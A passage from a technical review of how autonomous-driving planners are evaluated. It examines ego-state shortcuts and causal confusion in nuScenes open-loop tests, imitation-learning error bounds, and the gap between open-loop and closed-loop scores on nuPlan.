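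Comparison with Ego-MLP can change how the results of *CogDriver* (2025) are interpreted. Its planner produces language descriptions of the scene as well as a path, and the paper tests versions with different language components removed. The L2 error stays at 0.34 m throughout, which the paper presents as evidence that richer reasoning doesn't harm planning accuracy. The error would also stay constant if the language components had little effect on the path. Without its descriptions of the surroundings, the planner has a collision rate of 0.37% and crosses road boundaries in 3.33% of cases. These rates are almost identical to Ego-MLP's, if the scoring code is comparable.

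## What happens when the cameras are blanked or the speed reading is altered

Li and colleagues tested whether UniAD and VAD use their cameras by comparing versions of each planner with and without the ego state and by feeding a trained planner blank images and false speeds.

### Where the ego state enters

UniAD and VAD both build their BEV grid with a network called BEVFormer, which starts with a learned vector for each grid cell and then adds information from the camera images. Li and colleagues point out that before the image information is added, a small MLP converts the ego state into the same form as the learned vectors and combines it with them. Every module that later reads the grid, including the planning module, therefore has indirect access to the car's motion.

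The ego state makes little difference to perception. BEVFormer's mean average precision, a standard measure of detection accuracy, is 41.6 with it and 41.3 without it. The effect on planning is much larger:

| Average L2 error (m) | No ego state | BEV stage only | BEV stage and planner |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| UniAD | 1.03 | 0.66 | 0.46 |
| VAD-Base | 1.25 | 0.72 | 0.37 |

In both planners, adding the ego state at the BEV stage alone produces at least 60% of the total improvement. Some of these figures come from released models and others from models that Li and colleagues trained, so small differences may be due to differences in training. But the differences here are large and in the same direction for both planners.

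### Blank images and false speeds

Li and colleagues then changed the inputs to the released VAD-Base model that receives the ego state in both places, without retraining it. The model's detection score combines several measures of how well it finds and describes other road users.

| Change to the input | L2 error (m) | Collision rate (%) | CCR (%) | Detection score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
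| None | 0.37 | 0.33 | 2.47 | 45.5 |
| Artificial rain on the images | 0.45 | 0.29 | 2.89 | 29.1 |
| Blank images | 0.46 | 0.54 | 3.71 | 0.0 |
| Speed halved | 3.19 | 1.71 | 2.83 | 45.5 |
| Speed raised by half | 3.20 | 3.08 | 7.01 | 45.5 |
| Speed set to zero | 6.16 | 7.98 | 1.23 | 45.5 |

With blank images, the model detects no road users and no lanes, yet its L2 error rises by only 9 cm. Artificial rain cuts the detection score by a third and slightly lowers the collision rate, though the difference is only about two plans out of 5,119. False speeds leave detection intact but make the planned path far worse. When Li and colleagues set the speed to 100 m/s, the average error was 208 m.

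The errors from the moderate changes fit a simple rule. Suppose the planner scales the length of its path in proportion to the speed reading. If the car's true speed is $v$ and the reading is $kv$, the waypoint at time $t$ is then off by $|1-k|\,vt$. Averaged over the waypoints as in the ST-P3 protocol, this gives

$$\text{L2 error} \approx 1.25\,|1-k|\,\bar{v}$$

where $\bar{v}$ is the average speed in the test set and the 1.25 is in seconds. Halving the speed, raising it by half and setting it to zero imply average speeds of 5.1, 5.1 and 4.9 m/s. The close agreement suggests that VAD does scale its path with the reading, and that the images do almost nothing to correct it, even though successive frames contain evidence of the true speed.

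Li and colleagues conclude that the ego state dominates VAD's decisions and that such sensitivity carries considerable safety risks.

### How much these tests prove

The sensitivity to speed is weak evidence of a fault, since a sound planner would respond to speed too. It could also reasonably rely on the reading more than the images, because the reading was always right in training and a speed estimated from images is less precise. A false reading also conflicts with the images, which never happened in training, so the test mostly shows which of the two the model follows.

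Blanking the images removes information, while altering the speed supplies wrong information, so the two interventions aren't equivalent either. The proper counterpart to a false speed would be images from a different scene.

The blank-image result is more informative, especially when compared with the same test on a version of VAD without ego state. Blanking the images added 3.08 m to that version's L2 error, compared with 0.09 m for the version with ego state. The version without ego state clearly depends on its cameras, probably in large part to estimate the car's speed. When the model is given the speed directly, the images improve the average score much less.

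But that would also be true of an ideal planner if the drives were easy enough. Losing camera information can't raise a planner's error by more than that information had lowered it, and on these drives Ego-MLP reaches an error of 0.35 m without cameras. VAD with blank images does worse than Ego-MLP on all three metrics. Either VAD was using information from its images, or blank images are so unlike its training data that they disrupt the rest of the network.

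A small average increase can also come from large changes in a few scenes. If the whole 9 cm increase came from the 13% of samples with a turn command, the error in those samples would have risen by about 0.7 m. Li and colleagues don't break this result down by command, but in their results at three seconds, blank images raised the number of plans crossing a road boundary from about 259 to 396, and collisions from about 34 to 62.

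Situations that require a reaction to something in the road are even rarer. In *Perceives but Doesn't Brake*, Cercola, Luo and colleagues (2026) searched nuScenes for frames in which a moving car is still approaching a stationary obstacle in its path at speed, and found only a handful. If a planner lost all ability to stop for obstacles, its average score on such a test set would barely change.

### A planner without perception tasks

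Li and colleagues built a camera-based planner called BEV-Planner as a simpler case to study. It computes a BEV grid from the current images and combines it with the grids from four earlier moments. A learned vector then gathers information from the grid, and a small MLP turns the result into waypoints. The network is trained only to stay close to the human driver's path. It never learns to detect road users or map lanes, so it needs no human labels.

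| BEV-Planner | L2 error (m) | Collision rate (%) | CCR (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No ego state | 0.55 | 0.59 | 4.26 |
| Ego state at the BEV stage | 0.46 | 0.49 | 4.21 |
| Ego state at the BEV stage and in the planner | 0.35 | 0.34 | 3.16 |

When none of the three planners uses ego state, BEV-Planner has about half the L2 error of UniAD or VAD, and fewer collisions. It leaves the road more often than either, which is unsurprising because it wasn't trained to recognize roads. With ego state in both places, its L2 error and collision rate almost match those of VAD and Ego-MLP. Li and colleagues argue that its score is therefore weak evidence of the quality of its design, and that results from planners with ego state shouldn't be used to compare their other components.

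A version of BEV-Planner with neither ego state nor earlier frames still had an error of 0.57 m, only 2 cm more than the version with earlier frames. This is hard to explain if the network estimates speed from the change between images, because removing those frames should then have increased the error much more. The network may instead infer a likely speed from the appearance of the scene, such as the distance to the car in front, but Li and colleagues don't test this.

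Li and colleagues looked at where the BEV grid was most active. Without ego state, activity was concentrated ahead of the car, where a driver would look. With ego state, it was concentrated close around the car and often behind it, and training converged much faster. They suspect that ego state removed the need to learn from the images, so the network learned almost nothing useful from them. The activity maps fit that explanation, but they cover only a few scenes, and strong activity in a cell doesn't establish that the planner uses it.

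### When learning the map helps

Because BEV-Planner had a high CCR, Li and colleagues tried training it to map lanes and road boundaries as well, without giving it any ego state. The CCR fell from 4.26% to 2.60%, but the L2 error rose from 0.55 to 0.96 m and the collision rate from 0.59% to 0.89%. The network with the map task had started from weights trained on mapping, so as a check they gave BEV-Planner the same starting weights without the map task. Its scores improved slightly, so the starting weights did not cause the worse L2 error and collision rate.

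Splitting the results by driving command gives a different picture:

| | Straight, no map task | Straight, map task | Turns, no map task | Turns, map task |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| L2 error (m) | 0.48 | 0.97 | 0.81 | 0.89 |
| Collision rate (%) | 0.40 | 0.91 | 2.25 | 0.78 |

The map task cut collisions by about two thirds in turns but more than doubled them on straight roads. Because 87% of the samples are on straight roads, the average collision rate rose. On a test set with as many turns as straights, the network with the map task would have had the lower collision rate.

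Li and colleagues suggest that lane information adds little on a straight road and may interfere with planning. Competition between the two training goals could have the same effect, in which case a larger network or a different balance between the goals might prevent it. The evidence on turns is also thin, because the improvement at three seconds amounts to roughly 19 plans from a single pair of networks. Still, the experiment shows that the mix of recorded drives can make useful perception look harmful, even when the planner has no ego state to use as a shortcut.

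### The same tests on vision-language planners

Many planners from 2025 and 2026 are built on vision-language models (VLMs), which take images and text as input and produce text. Developers often write the ego state into the prompt as numbers, so it is easy to remove either the images or the ego state.

In *More Than Meets the Eye?*, Song, Huai and colleagues (2025) trained VLM planners on about 50,000 samples from nuPlan. The text input contained the car's current state, its past path and its navigation goal. The planners' scores are out of 100 and cover at most three seconds of driving. In the closed-loop test, other road users repeat their recorded movements.

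| Planner | Open-loop score | Closed-loop score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Images and text | 92.58 | 92.60 |
| Text only | 92.92 | 92.54 |
| Images and text, with written reasoning | 92.56 | 92.38 |
| The same planner, tested with images from a contradictory scene | 92.36 | 92.27 |
| Trained with images and written reasoning, without the text inputs | 54.56 | 79.19 |

A planner trained without images matches the full one (second row), so this test doesn't require images. A planner trained with images barely changes when it receives the wrong ones (fourth row), so it doesn't use them much. Swapped images are a fairer test than blank ones because they look like normal input. However, a planner could learn to ignore images because it rarely needed them to fit the training data.

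Song and colleagues also altered the velocity reading given to a planner that they had trained further with reinforcement learning. They added a sideways component equal to a fraction $\delta$ of the speed $v$ and divided the resulting shift in the plan's endpoint by $\delta vT$, where $T$ is the length of the plan in seconds. A ratio of 1 means the endpoint moved as far as the added velocity would carry the car. At $\delta = 0.02$ the ratio was 1.00, and at $\delta = 0.1$ it was 2.17, with an average shift of 5.89 m.

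The objection to the VAD speed test is weaker here, because relying on a velocity reading would explain a ratio of 1 but not one above 2. The planner may have learned that a small sideways velocity usually marks the start of a turn or lane change. That would be a reasonable pattern to learn, but it shouldn't determine the plan when the images show an ordinary straight road. When Song and colleagues mirrored the past path from left to right, the planned manoeuvre also switched direction, while the model's written reasoning still supported the original direction.

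Results on nuScenes show the same pattern to varying degrees. *OpenDriveVLA* (2025) reports an L2 error under the ST-P3 protocol of 0.39 m without visual input, compared with 0.75 m without ego state and 0.75 m without the past path. The version without the past path still had images, ego state and the driving command, but it did much worse than Ego-MLP. Its score therefore reflects how well the model learned to use its inputs as much as what the inputs contain.

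In *NaviDriveVLM* (2026), adding images to the path-prediction model lowered its average error over six seconds only from 1.515 to 1.476 m. But that model also receives written reasoning from a larger VLM, so visual information may already reach it as text.

In *Does Visual Information Play a Decisive Role in Vision-Language-Action Model Driving Behavior?*, He, Lu and colleagues (2026) tested Impromptu-VLA, a three-billion-parameter planner, in both open and closed loop. Removing the image raised its open-loop L2 error on nuScenes from 0.311 to 0.333 m and lowered its safety score in NeuroNCAP, a closed-loop test, by 14.6%. The researchers take this as a sign that closed-loop driving depends more on vision.

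The paper's other results make that conclusion less secure. The planner collided in 76.6% of the NeuroNCAP scenarios even with a clear image, so its driving had little room to get worse. Reducing the image to a tenth of its resolution lowered the score by 31.5%, more than removing the image did, and shuffling large blocks of visual information raised the score by 8.0%. If the planner used vision consistently, more damage to the image should generally have led to worse driving.

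*GatedVLA with Camera-Based Emergency Braking* (2026), a technical report on a driving competition entry, provides a counterexample. Its open-loop validation set has 240 samples, split equally between left turns, right turns and straight driving. The planner's error at the final waypoint was 1.41 m with black frames and around 1.1 m with images. Images do seem to matter more when two thirds of the samples are turns. However, the model and dataset also differ from those in the nuScenes tests, so the mix of drives may not be the whole reason.

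### Changing the hazard instead of the whole image

Cercola and colleagues removed inputs from Alpamayo-1.5, a VLM-based planner that writes out its reasoning before producing a path. Removing the car's past motion changed the planned travel distance far more than blanking the cameras did, about 12 times as much in a sample of unusual events such as roadworks. This gap was much smaller for sideways movement. A planner can therefore use its cameras for steering while relying on past motion for speed, and a single L2 figure does not show this difference.

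Their more specific test used pairs of simulated scenes that were identical except for a stationary obstacle in the car's lane. The car's past motion was the same in both, so any difference between the plans came from the obstacle. At the first group of sites, 58.1% of the planned paths ran into it. Yet a simple classifier could detect the obstacle from the network's internal visual features with near-perfect accuracy. The planner often braked, but too late.

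Cercola and colleagues then added a term to the path-generation step to penalise paths that reached the obstacle, using its exact position. They left the network's weights unchanged, and the share of paths that hit the obstacle fell to 14.5%. In all the remaining cases, the obstacle was only 8 m ahead, where the car sometimes had no room to stop. The network could thus represent the obstacle and could plan a stop for it, but the representation had too little influence on the plan. This is much better evidence of a fault than sensitivity to speed, because a sound planner should respond to the obstacle however it uses its speed reading.

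One supporting result is less persuasive. In 273 recorded scenes, the planned distance correlated with the car's speed (0.645) but not with the distance to an object ahead (0.009). Most of those objects were cars parked at the kerb that didn't require braking, so a good planner's output would also show little correlation with that distance.

They also ran versions of the test on two other models. Senna, which outputs driving decisions in words, chose to slow down or stop in 12% of cases both with and without the obstacle. VaVAM, which predicts a path from video without an explicit ego state, planned very short paths when it received the same frame repeatedly. It had apparently learned to infer the car's speed from the video, so repeating a frame, which makes the car appear stationary, affected it much as a zero speed reading affected VAD.

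A planner that responds to images may still be responding to the wrong part of them. Oh and Lee (2026), in *Teaching VLMs What to Say, Not How to Reason*, fine-tuned VLMs to watch videos of traffic accidents and choose whether to stop, slow down or keep going. They then masked either the object that caused the accident, an irrelevant object or a patch of background. People changed their decisions mainly when the cause was masked. One model, Qwen2.5-VL-3B, changed its decision about 46% of the time under all three conditions, and most of the other models also responded similarly whichever region was masked. Such a high rate for a patch of background suggests that the answers were already unstable. A test that only blanked the whole image would have made these models look highly sensitive to vision.

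## Why a test on recorded drives can hide causal confusion

The planner that Cercola and colleagues tested often ran into an obstacle that its own network could detect. An open-loop score can miss this fault, partly because nuScenes contains few moments that would expose it. A recorded drive also gives the planner information that the human driver has already extracted from the scene.

### The argument step by step

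In the earlier red-light example, the car's speed and acceleration readings changed as soon as the driver braked for the queue. A planner that receives these readings benefits from the driver having looked at the road, even if it doesn't use its own cameras.

On most recorded drives, the ego-state readings predict most of the car's motion over the next three seconds. Because the test starts every prediction from the human driver's recorded path, the readings reflect a competent driver's decisions even when the planner's plans are bad.

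Two very different planners can get similar scores on recorded drives. Suppose one plans from the scene and the other extends the car's current motion. Their plans agree when the scene calls for no response or the human driver has already responded, and differ only when the driver is about to do something new.

In closed loop, the car's speed results from the planner's own earlier plans. If those plans ignored the queue, the speed does not reflect it, so only the planner that uses the scene still brakes.

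This argument establishes that a test can hide the fault, not that any particular planner has it.

### A planner that never starts to brake

Suppose a planner matches the human exactly, except that it never starts to brake. Once the human is braking, the planner reads the deceleration and continues it correctly. In 5% of the samples, the human begins braking at 2 m/s² just as the planner makes its prediction. (The 5% is an assumption, not a count from nuScenes.) After $t$ seconds, the plan in those samples is too far ahead by

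$$e(t) = \tfrac{1}{2} \cdot 2 \cdot t^2 = t^2 \text{ metres}$$

The errors at 1, 2 and 3 seconds are 1, 4 and 9 m, with a mean of 4.67 m. The other 95% of the samples have no error, so the average over the test is

$$0.05 \times 4.67 + 0.95 \times 0 \approx 0.23 \text{ m}$$

This calculation uses the UniAD protocol, under which UniAD scores 1.03 m and ExploreVLA scores 0.77 m. Under the ST-P3 protocol, the never-braking planner scores about 0.10 m and AD-MLP scores 0.29 m.

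The example slightly understates the average error, because samples taken shortly before the braking begins also include some of it in their three seconds. If braking begins once in every 20 samples, counting all six affected samples raises the averages to 0.53 m under the UniAD protocol and 0.20 m under ST-P3's. Both are still lower than those planners' scores.

The collision rate can miss the fault too. Suppose the car is travelling at 10 m/s when the braking begins. The human driver stops after 25 m, 6 m behind the queue. The plan that never brakes reaches 30 m after three seconds, 1 m short of the queue. It would hit the queue a tenth of a second later, but the test covers only those three seconds. The next sample starts with the car already braking, and the planner completes the stop.

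### Two averages over different situations

Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, express the difference as two expectations, or averages. Let $s$ be a situation, including both the scene and the car's motion, and let $\ell(s,\pi)$ be the penalty when planner $\pi$ departs from the expert's action in that situation. The expert $\pi^*$ produces situations with distribution $d_{\pi^*}$, and the planner produces them with distribution $d_\pi$. The open-loop and closed-loop risks are then

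$$R_{\text{open}}(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{s \sim d_{\pi^*}}[\ell(s,\pi)], \qquad R_{\text{closed}}(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{s \sim d_{\pi}}[\ell(s,\pi)]$$

Ordinary imitation training minimises the open-loop risk, although the closed-loop risk is what matters on the road. The two expressions use the same planner and penalty and differ only in the situations they cover. Human drivers almost never travel at 10 m/s with a stationary queue 10 m ahead, so a planner's behaviour in that situation hardly affects its open-loop risk, even though the never-braking planner reaches that situation at every queue.

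The closed-loop risk is harder to measure this way, because it requires knowing what the expert would do in situations no expert reached. Closed-loop tests usually count events such as collisions instead.

Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, proved a bound on the cost of imitation that grows with the square of the horizon, the number of steps in the task. Ross and colleagues state it as

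$$J(\pi) \le J(\pi^*) + T^2\varepsilon$$

where $J$ is the expected total cost over $T$ steps and $\varepsilon$ is the planner's open-loop risk. The result assumes that each step costs between 0 and 1. It also assumes that the penalty $\ell$ is 1 when the planner's action differs from the expert's and 0 when it matches, or is at least never smaller than that.

The square comes from multiplying two bounds that each grow with $T$. If the planner departs from the expert with probability $\varepsilon$ at each step, the chance of at least one departure in $T$ steps is at most $T\varepsilon$. After that, the planner may be in unfamiliar situations and incur the full cost at every remaining step, of which there are at most $T$.

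The never-braking planner differs from the human in 5% of the samples, so $\varepsilon$ is 0.05. At two plans per second, ten seconds of driving is 20 steps, and $T^2\varepsilon$ is $20^2 \times 0.05 = 20$. This is also the maximum possible cost over 20 steps, so for drives of ten seconds or longer, the bound guarantees nothing about the planner's driving.

Some problems reach this worst-case bound, but Ross and colleagues also prove that the extra cost is at most $uT\varepsilon$ if $\varepsilon$ is instead the error rate in the situations the planner itself reaches, and if no single mistake would add more than $u$ to the total cost were the expert then to take over. $u$ is small when the expert could recover within a few steps. To reduce errors in the situations the planner reaches, their training method, DAgger, lets the planner act, collects the expert's action for each of those situations,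 and adds these examples to the training data.

Some driving mistakes, such as a slight drift within the lane, are easy to recover from, but a missed braking point can be corrected only for a short time. In the queue example, a driver who took over would have about two and a half seconds to start braking hard, at 8 m/s².

Later work has changed this result in both directions. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, show that learning from recordings doesn't always lead to quadratic growth. The cost grows only linearly under these conditions:

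- The training uses logarithmic loss, which penalises the network for giving the expert's action a low probability.
- The expert always acts the same way in the same situation.
- The learner uses one policy for all time steps.
- The network is capable of representing the expert's policy.

In an experiment with a simulated walking robot, the imitator's shortfall, adjusted for run length, didn't grow on longer runs. But Ego-MLP can't meet the condition that the learner be able to represent the expert's policy, because a human driver responds to things that Ego-MLP's inputs omit.

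Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, are more pessimistic. They point out that the all-or-nothing penalty does not suit continuous actions, because a learned steering angle almost never equals the expert's exactly. They construct problems in which a smooth, deterministic imitator's error when it acts on its own exceeds its error on the expert's data by a factor that grows exponentially with the horizon, even though the system itself damps small disturbances. In their simulations, executing several predicted actions before predicting again reduced this growth. They also prove that plain imitation avoids exponential growth if the expert's data are spread widely enough.

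These theorems don't depend on causal confusion, so they apply even to a planner that uses the right inputs.

### When more information makes driving worse

De Haan and colleagues looked for a more specific symptom of causal confusion, in which an extra input makes the learner behave worse. They trained identical networks on the same demonstrations, with and without an input showing the expert's previous action. In the video game Pong, the extra input reduced the error on held-out demonstrations but lowered the network's scores when it played the game.

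In a driving experiment in the game *Grand Theft Auto V*, Wang and colleagues compared a network that received the car's past path with one that didn't.

| | With past path | Without past path |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Error on held-out recordings (perplexity) | 0.834 | 0.989 |
| Distance | 145 | 269 |
| Interventions | 2.94 | 1.30 |
| Collisions | 6.49 | 3.38 |

The network with the past path predicted the recordings better but drove worse on all three driving measures. The difference in collisions is the least certain because the figures vary widely (6.49 ± 5.72 with the past path, 3.38 ± 2.55 without it). AD-MLP also receives the past path, and its designers tested it only open-loop.

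De Haan and colleagues explain the symptom with a causal graph in which the previous situation and action influence everything the learner observes now. As a result, some observations, such as the dashboard brake light, accompany the expert's next action without causing it. A robust policy has to predict what the expert would do if somebody set the observation from outside, which they write as $p(A \mid do(X))$ for action $A$ and observation $X$. For example, switching on the brake light by hand wouldn't make a driver brake.

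Their remedy also relies on intervention, because one can't in general identify causes from recordings alone. They train a network that works with any subset of the inputs, then select a subset by letting the resulting policies act or by asking the expert about chosen situations.

### Speed is also a real cause

In *Feedback in Imitation Learning* (2021), Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues reject the causal diagnosis. They argue that the learner in those experiments could observe all the relevant variables, so there was no hidden common cause. In their view, plain imitation would learn the right rule if it had unlimited data covering every situation and a flexible enough network. They attribute the failure to limited data or a limited model, made worse because the learner's actions affect its later inputs. In their example, a car has learned that braking usually follows braking. It brakes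 once by mistake, then keeps braking because it has just braked.

They also note that a controller often needs its past actions to behave smoothly, so removing them has a drawback. They accept that a hidden cause would cause harm even with unlimited data. Real drives may well contain such causes, since a driver can react to something the cameras don't capture clearly.

This dispute matters more for choosing a remedy than for judging the test. Under either explanation, the learner relies on an input whose relation to the right action changes once the learner controls the car, and a score on recorded drives doesn't reflect that change.

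The objection is even stronger for speed, which is a real cause of where the car goes. If the car has speed $v$ now and acceleration $a(\tau)$ at each future moment $\tau$, the distance it covers in $t$ seconds is

$$s(t) = vt + \int_0^t (t-\tau)\,a(\tau)\,d\tau$$

Every planner needs the term $vt$, which is basic physics, so using speed to calculate it isn't causal confusion. The integral depends on the driver's future decisions, which in turn depend on the scene. A planner is causally confused if it infers future acceleration from the car's present motion when it should infer it from the queue or the traffic light. Present acceleration is still a reasonable starting point, because a car's acceleration doesn't change instantly.

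Altering the speed reading is therefore an ambiguous test, because it changes $vt$, which should affect the plan, and may also change the planner's estimate of future acceleration.

### How the terms spread

De Haan and colleagues put "causal confusion" in their title but mostly wrote "causal misidentification", which they defined as an imitating policy failing because it misidentifies the causes of the expert's actions. They noted that earlier driving papers had reported the same symptom, worse driving when history was added, without giving a causal explanation. Codevilla and colleagues soon reported causal confusion in more realistic simulated driving.

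*Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) credits de Haan and colleagues with identifying causal confusion and studies a narrower form, the "copycat problem". A learner with this problem uses past observations to recover the expert's previous action and repeats it. *Initial State Interventions for Deconfounded Imitation Learning* (Pfrommer, Bai and colleagues, 2023) describes causally confused agents as having a low open-loop loss but performing poorly in closed loop.

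The term "shortcut" probably came into the nuScenes debate from the broader machine-learning literature. Jiang and colleagues used it in the VAD paper, and Li and colleagues wrote that a network could use the ego state as a shortcut on straight drives.

By 2025 the two terms had begun to merge. *Decoupling Scene Perception and Ego Status* treats the "ego-status shortcut" as a form of causal confusion and says that affected planners "drive by inertia". It attributes the problem mainly to planner designs that mix the ego state into the BEV features early, though it accepts that unbalanced data make the problem worse. It also cites a 2005 paper by Muller and colleagues for causal confusion, although that paper appeared well before de Haan and colleagues introduced their causal account.

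In *CausalVAD*, Tang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) call reliance on the car's past motion a classic case of causal confusion. But their planner's corrections mainly target misleading associations within the scene. For example, a planner may learn to slow down at every junction because other cars often brake there. A better score for CausalVAD is therefore weak evidence that it relies less on the car's past motion.

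Using "shortcut" and "causal confusion" interchangeably makes it easy to mistake a property of the data for a property of a planner. nuScenes can contain a shortcut even if some planners don't use it.

### Three explanations and the evidence for each

*Scalable Offline Metrics for Autonomous Driving* (Aich, Kulkarni and Ohn-Bar, 2025) gives three reasons why offline scores diverge from actual driving: recorded drives are mostly uneventful, L2 error is a crude measure of good driving, and small errors can grow in closed loop. The first two correspond to the claims that the data are easy and the metrics lenient. The third is the problem described by Ross and Bagnell's bound, which is distinct from causal confusion.

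In the braking example, the planner is confused by construction, but the data and the metric help to hide the fault. If braking began in half the samples instead of 5%, the same metric would give an error of 2.33 m. If the metric reported the average error in the worst 5% of samples, the score on the original drives would be 4.67 m. Changing one thing at a time can separate the explanations on nuScenes too:

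| Explanation | Test | Evidence from nuScenes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Easy data | Keep the metric and change the mix of drives | Training BEV-Planner to map the road increases collisions on straights but reduces them in turns |
| Lenient metrics | Keep the plans and change the metric | Ego-MLP matches UniAD's collision rate but crosses road boundaries almost twice as often |
| Confused planners | Change the planner's inputs, or let it drive | Blank images barely raise VAD's L2 error when it has the ego state |

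The score of an ego-only network shows that a planner can do that well on the test without seeing the road, but it does not show how any other planner reached the same score. Similarly, if a student passes a multiple-choice exam by always picking the longest answer, the exam is poor, but the other students may still have known the subject.

A sound planner could produce the VAD result on easy drives, so that result alone doesn't show causal confusion. Testing the other planners for it requires changing their inputs or letting them drive in closed loop. Researchers working with nuPlan and CARLA have done both, by training planners with and without parts of the ego state and then letting them drive.

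## Open-loop and closed-loop scores on nuPlan

nuPlan's software can score the same planner open-loop and closed-loop on the same recorded scenes. If open-loop accuracy were a good guide to driving, the two scores would put planners in much the same order. Dauner, Hallgarten and colleagues (2023), in *Parting with Misconceptions about Learning-based Vehicle Motion Planning*, compared the scores a month after AD-MLP appeared and found something close to the reverse order.

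### How nuPlan scores a planner

Each test simulates 15 seconds of driving, starting from a moment in about 1,300 hours of recorded driving. The planner receives a detailed map and the position and speed of the surrounding road users. The simulator treats this information as exact, so poor perception can't explain a bad score.

The open-loop score compares each plan with the human driver's path over eight seconds. It combines average and final errors in position and heading, and it is zero for any scene where the plan strays too far from that path. All nuPlan scores run from 0 to 100.

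In closed loop, a controller steers a simulated car along the planned path, using only the first two seconds of it. Karnchanachari and colleagues define the score for a scene as

$$\text{score} = \prod_i m_i \times \frac{\sum_j w_j s_j}{\sum_j w_j}$$

The multipliers $m_i$ cover collisions that are the ego vehicle's fault, leaving the drivable area, driving against the traffic and failing to make progress. A serious violation sets its multiplier, and so the whole score, to zero. The terms $s_j$ cover time to collision (weight 5), progress along the human's route (5), the speed limit (4) and comfort (2). A planner that scores 0.6 for progress and full marks on everything else loses 12.5 points. The formula does not measure how close the planner is to the human's path at a particular moment.

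The closed-loop tests use either replayed traffic or reactive traffic, in which other vehicles use the Intelligent Driver Model (IDM) to keep their distance. IDM is more than twenty years old and can also serve as a planner for the ego vehicle.

### A rule that brakes for the car in front

The IDM planner searches the map for a sequence of lanes that leads to the goal and follows their centerline. It sets the car's acceleration with

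$$\text{acceleration} = a\,\bigl[\,1 - (v/v_0)^{\delta} - (s^*/s)^{2}\,\bigr]$$

where $v$ is the car's speed and $s$ is the gap to the vehicle ahead. On an empty road, a stationary car accelerates at the limit $a$. The second term reduces the acceleration as the car approaches its target speed $v_0$, and the exponent $\delta$ determines how late this happens. The third term grows as the gap shrinks towards the safety margin $s^*$.

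For example, suppose $a$ is 1 m/s², $v_0$ is 15 m/s, $\delta$ is 4 and $s^*$ is 20 m. A car travelling at 10 m/s accelerates at 0.80 m/s² on an empty road and at 0.55 m/s² with a vehicle 40 m ahead. With a gap of only 10 m, it brakes at 3.2 m/s². IDM brakes because of the gap, so it doesn't need a human to start braking first, unlike the planner in the red-light example, which extrapolated the car's motion.

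### The best forecaster can't see the traffic

Dauner and colleagues also built PDM-Open, a small MLP much like AD-MLP. Its inputs are the centerline for the next 120 m and the car's positions, velocities and accelerations over the last two seconds. It receives no information about other road users. They tested it on Val14, a set of 1,118 scenes covering 14 types of situation, alongside IDM and three learned planners that do receive information about traffic: Urban Driver, GC-PGP and PlanCNN. The table also includes two more of their own planners, PDM-Closed and PDM-Hybrid.

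| Planner | Open-loop | Closed-loop, reactive traffic | Closed-loop, replayed traffic |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| IDM | 38 | 77 | 76 |
| PDM-Closed | 42 | 92 | 93 |
| PlanCNN | 64 | 72 | 73 |
| Urban Driver | 82 | 50 | 53 |
| GC-PGP | 83 | 55 | 59 |
| PDM-Hybrid | 84 | 92 | 93 |
| PDM-Open | 86 | 54 | 50 |
| Recorded human path | 100 | 80 | 94 |

PDM-Open has the best open-loop score of any planner but a poor closed-loop score, which is expected because it would drive straight into a stationary queue. The results for Urban Driver and GC-PGP are more informative because these planners receive the positions of other road users and still drive about as badly.

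IDM has the opposite problem. In one scene, it took a different lane from the human driver but stayed safely on the road, so it scored high in closed loop and low in open loop. PDM-Open correctly predicted the human's lane in the same scene, but in closed loop it extrapolated its own small errors until the car left the road.

Dauner and colleagues raised IDM's open-loop score from 38 to 48 by cutting its acceleration limit $a$ from 1.0 to 0.1 m/s², but its closed-loop score with reactive traffic fell from 77 to 54. Because $a$ multiplies the whole equation, the change weakens braking as well as acceleration. The planner then comes closer to holding its current speed, which is probably why its forecasts improve.

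### Eight seconds instead of three

On nuScenes, a network needed little beyond the car's own motion to match the leading planners. Dauner and colleagues tested how far that holds on nuPlan by giving PDM-Open different inputs:

| Inputs to PDM-Open | Open-loop | Closed-loop, reactive traffic | Closed-loop, replayed traffic |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Current ego state | 69 | 51 | 50 |
| Current and past ego state | 72 | 38 | 34 |
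| Current ego state and centerline | 85 | 54 | 53 |
| Current and past ego state, and centerline | 86 | 54 | 50 |

A planner given only the ego state scores 69 in open loop, well below the leaders but above PlanCNN, which receives the map and the traffic but not the ego state. Adding the centerline raises the score to 85, so a planner can score well without information about the traffic. It does need some information about the road, because a car travelling at 15 m/s covers 120 m in the eight seconds of this longer test and meets more bends and junctions that can't be predicted from its present motion.

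The comparison with nuScenes isn't exact, because Ego-MLP received a driving command, while the version of PDM-Open with only the ego state received no navigation information. The centerline supplies both the shape of the road and the route, so part of the 16-point gain may come from the route information.

The harm from adding the past ego state depends on what else the planner receives. Without the centerline, adding it improved the open-loop score by 3 points but lowered the closed-loop score with reactive traffic by 13. De Haan and colleagues had looked for this symptom, better prediction together with worse driving. With the centerline, adding the past ego state made no difference to the closed-loop score in reactive traffic and lowered it by 3 points in replayed traffic.

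### Simulating 15 proposals

PDM-Closed improves on IDM by trying several plans before choosing one. It finds the centerline and forecasts that every other road user will keep its current speed and direction. It then uses IDM to generate 15 proposals by combining five target speeds (20% to 100% of the speed limit) with three lateral positions (on the centerline or 1 m to either side).

The planner simulates each proposal for four seconds with a copy of nuPlan's controller and vehicle model, so it can allow for the controller's errors in following a path. It scores the results for compliance with traffic rules, progress and comfort, using a formula close to nuPlan's own. NAVSIM later reused this scoring. PDM-Closed extends the best proposal to eight seconds, but brakes hard instead if that proposal would lead to a collision within two seconds.

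Every part of this procedure helps. The closed-loop score with reactive traffic falls from 92 to 89 without the sideways proposals, to 88 without the different target speeds and to 86 without the forecasts. The forecasts hardly need to be good, though. *Perfect Prediction or Plenty of Proposals?* (2025) replaced them with the other road users' true future movements, and the score with replayed traffic rose only from 92.8 to 93.8. That suggests that few Val14 scenes require a subtle prediction of what other drivers will do. (The same paper reports a score of about 40 with no predictions, far below Dauner and colleagues' 86. The two tests probably removed different things.)

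### Doubling the open-loop score without changing the driving

PDM-Hybrid adds a learned correction to the later part of PDM-Closed's plan:

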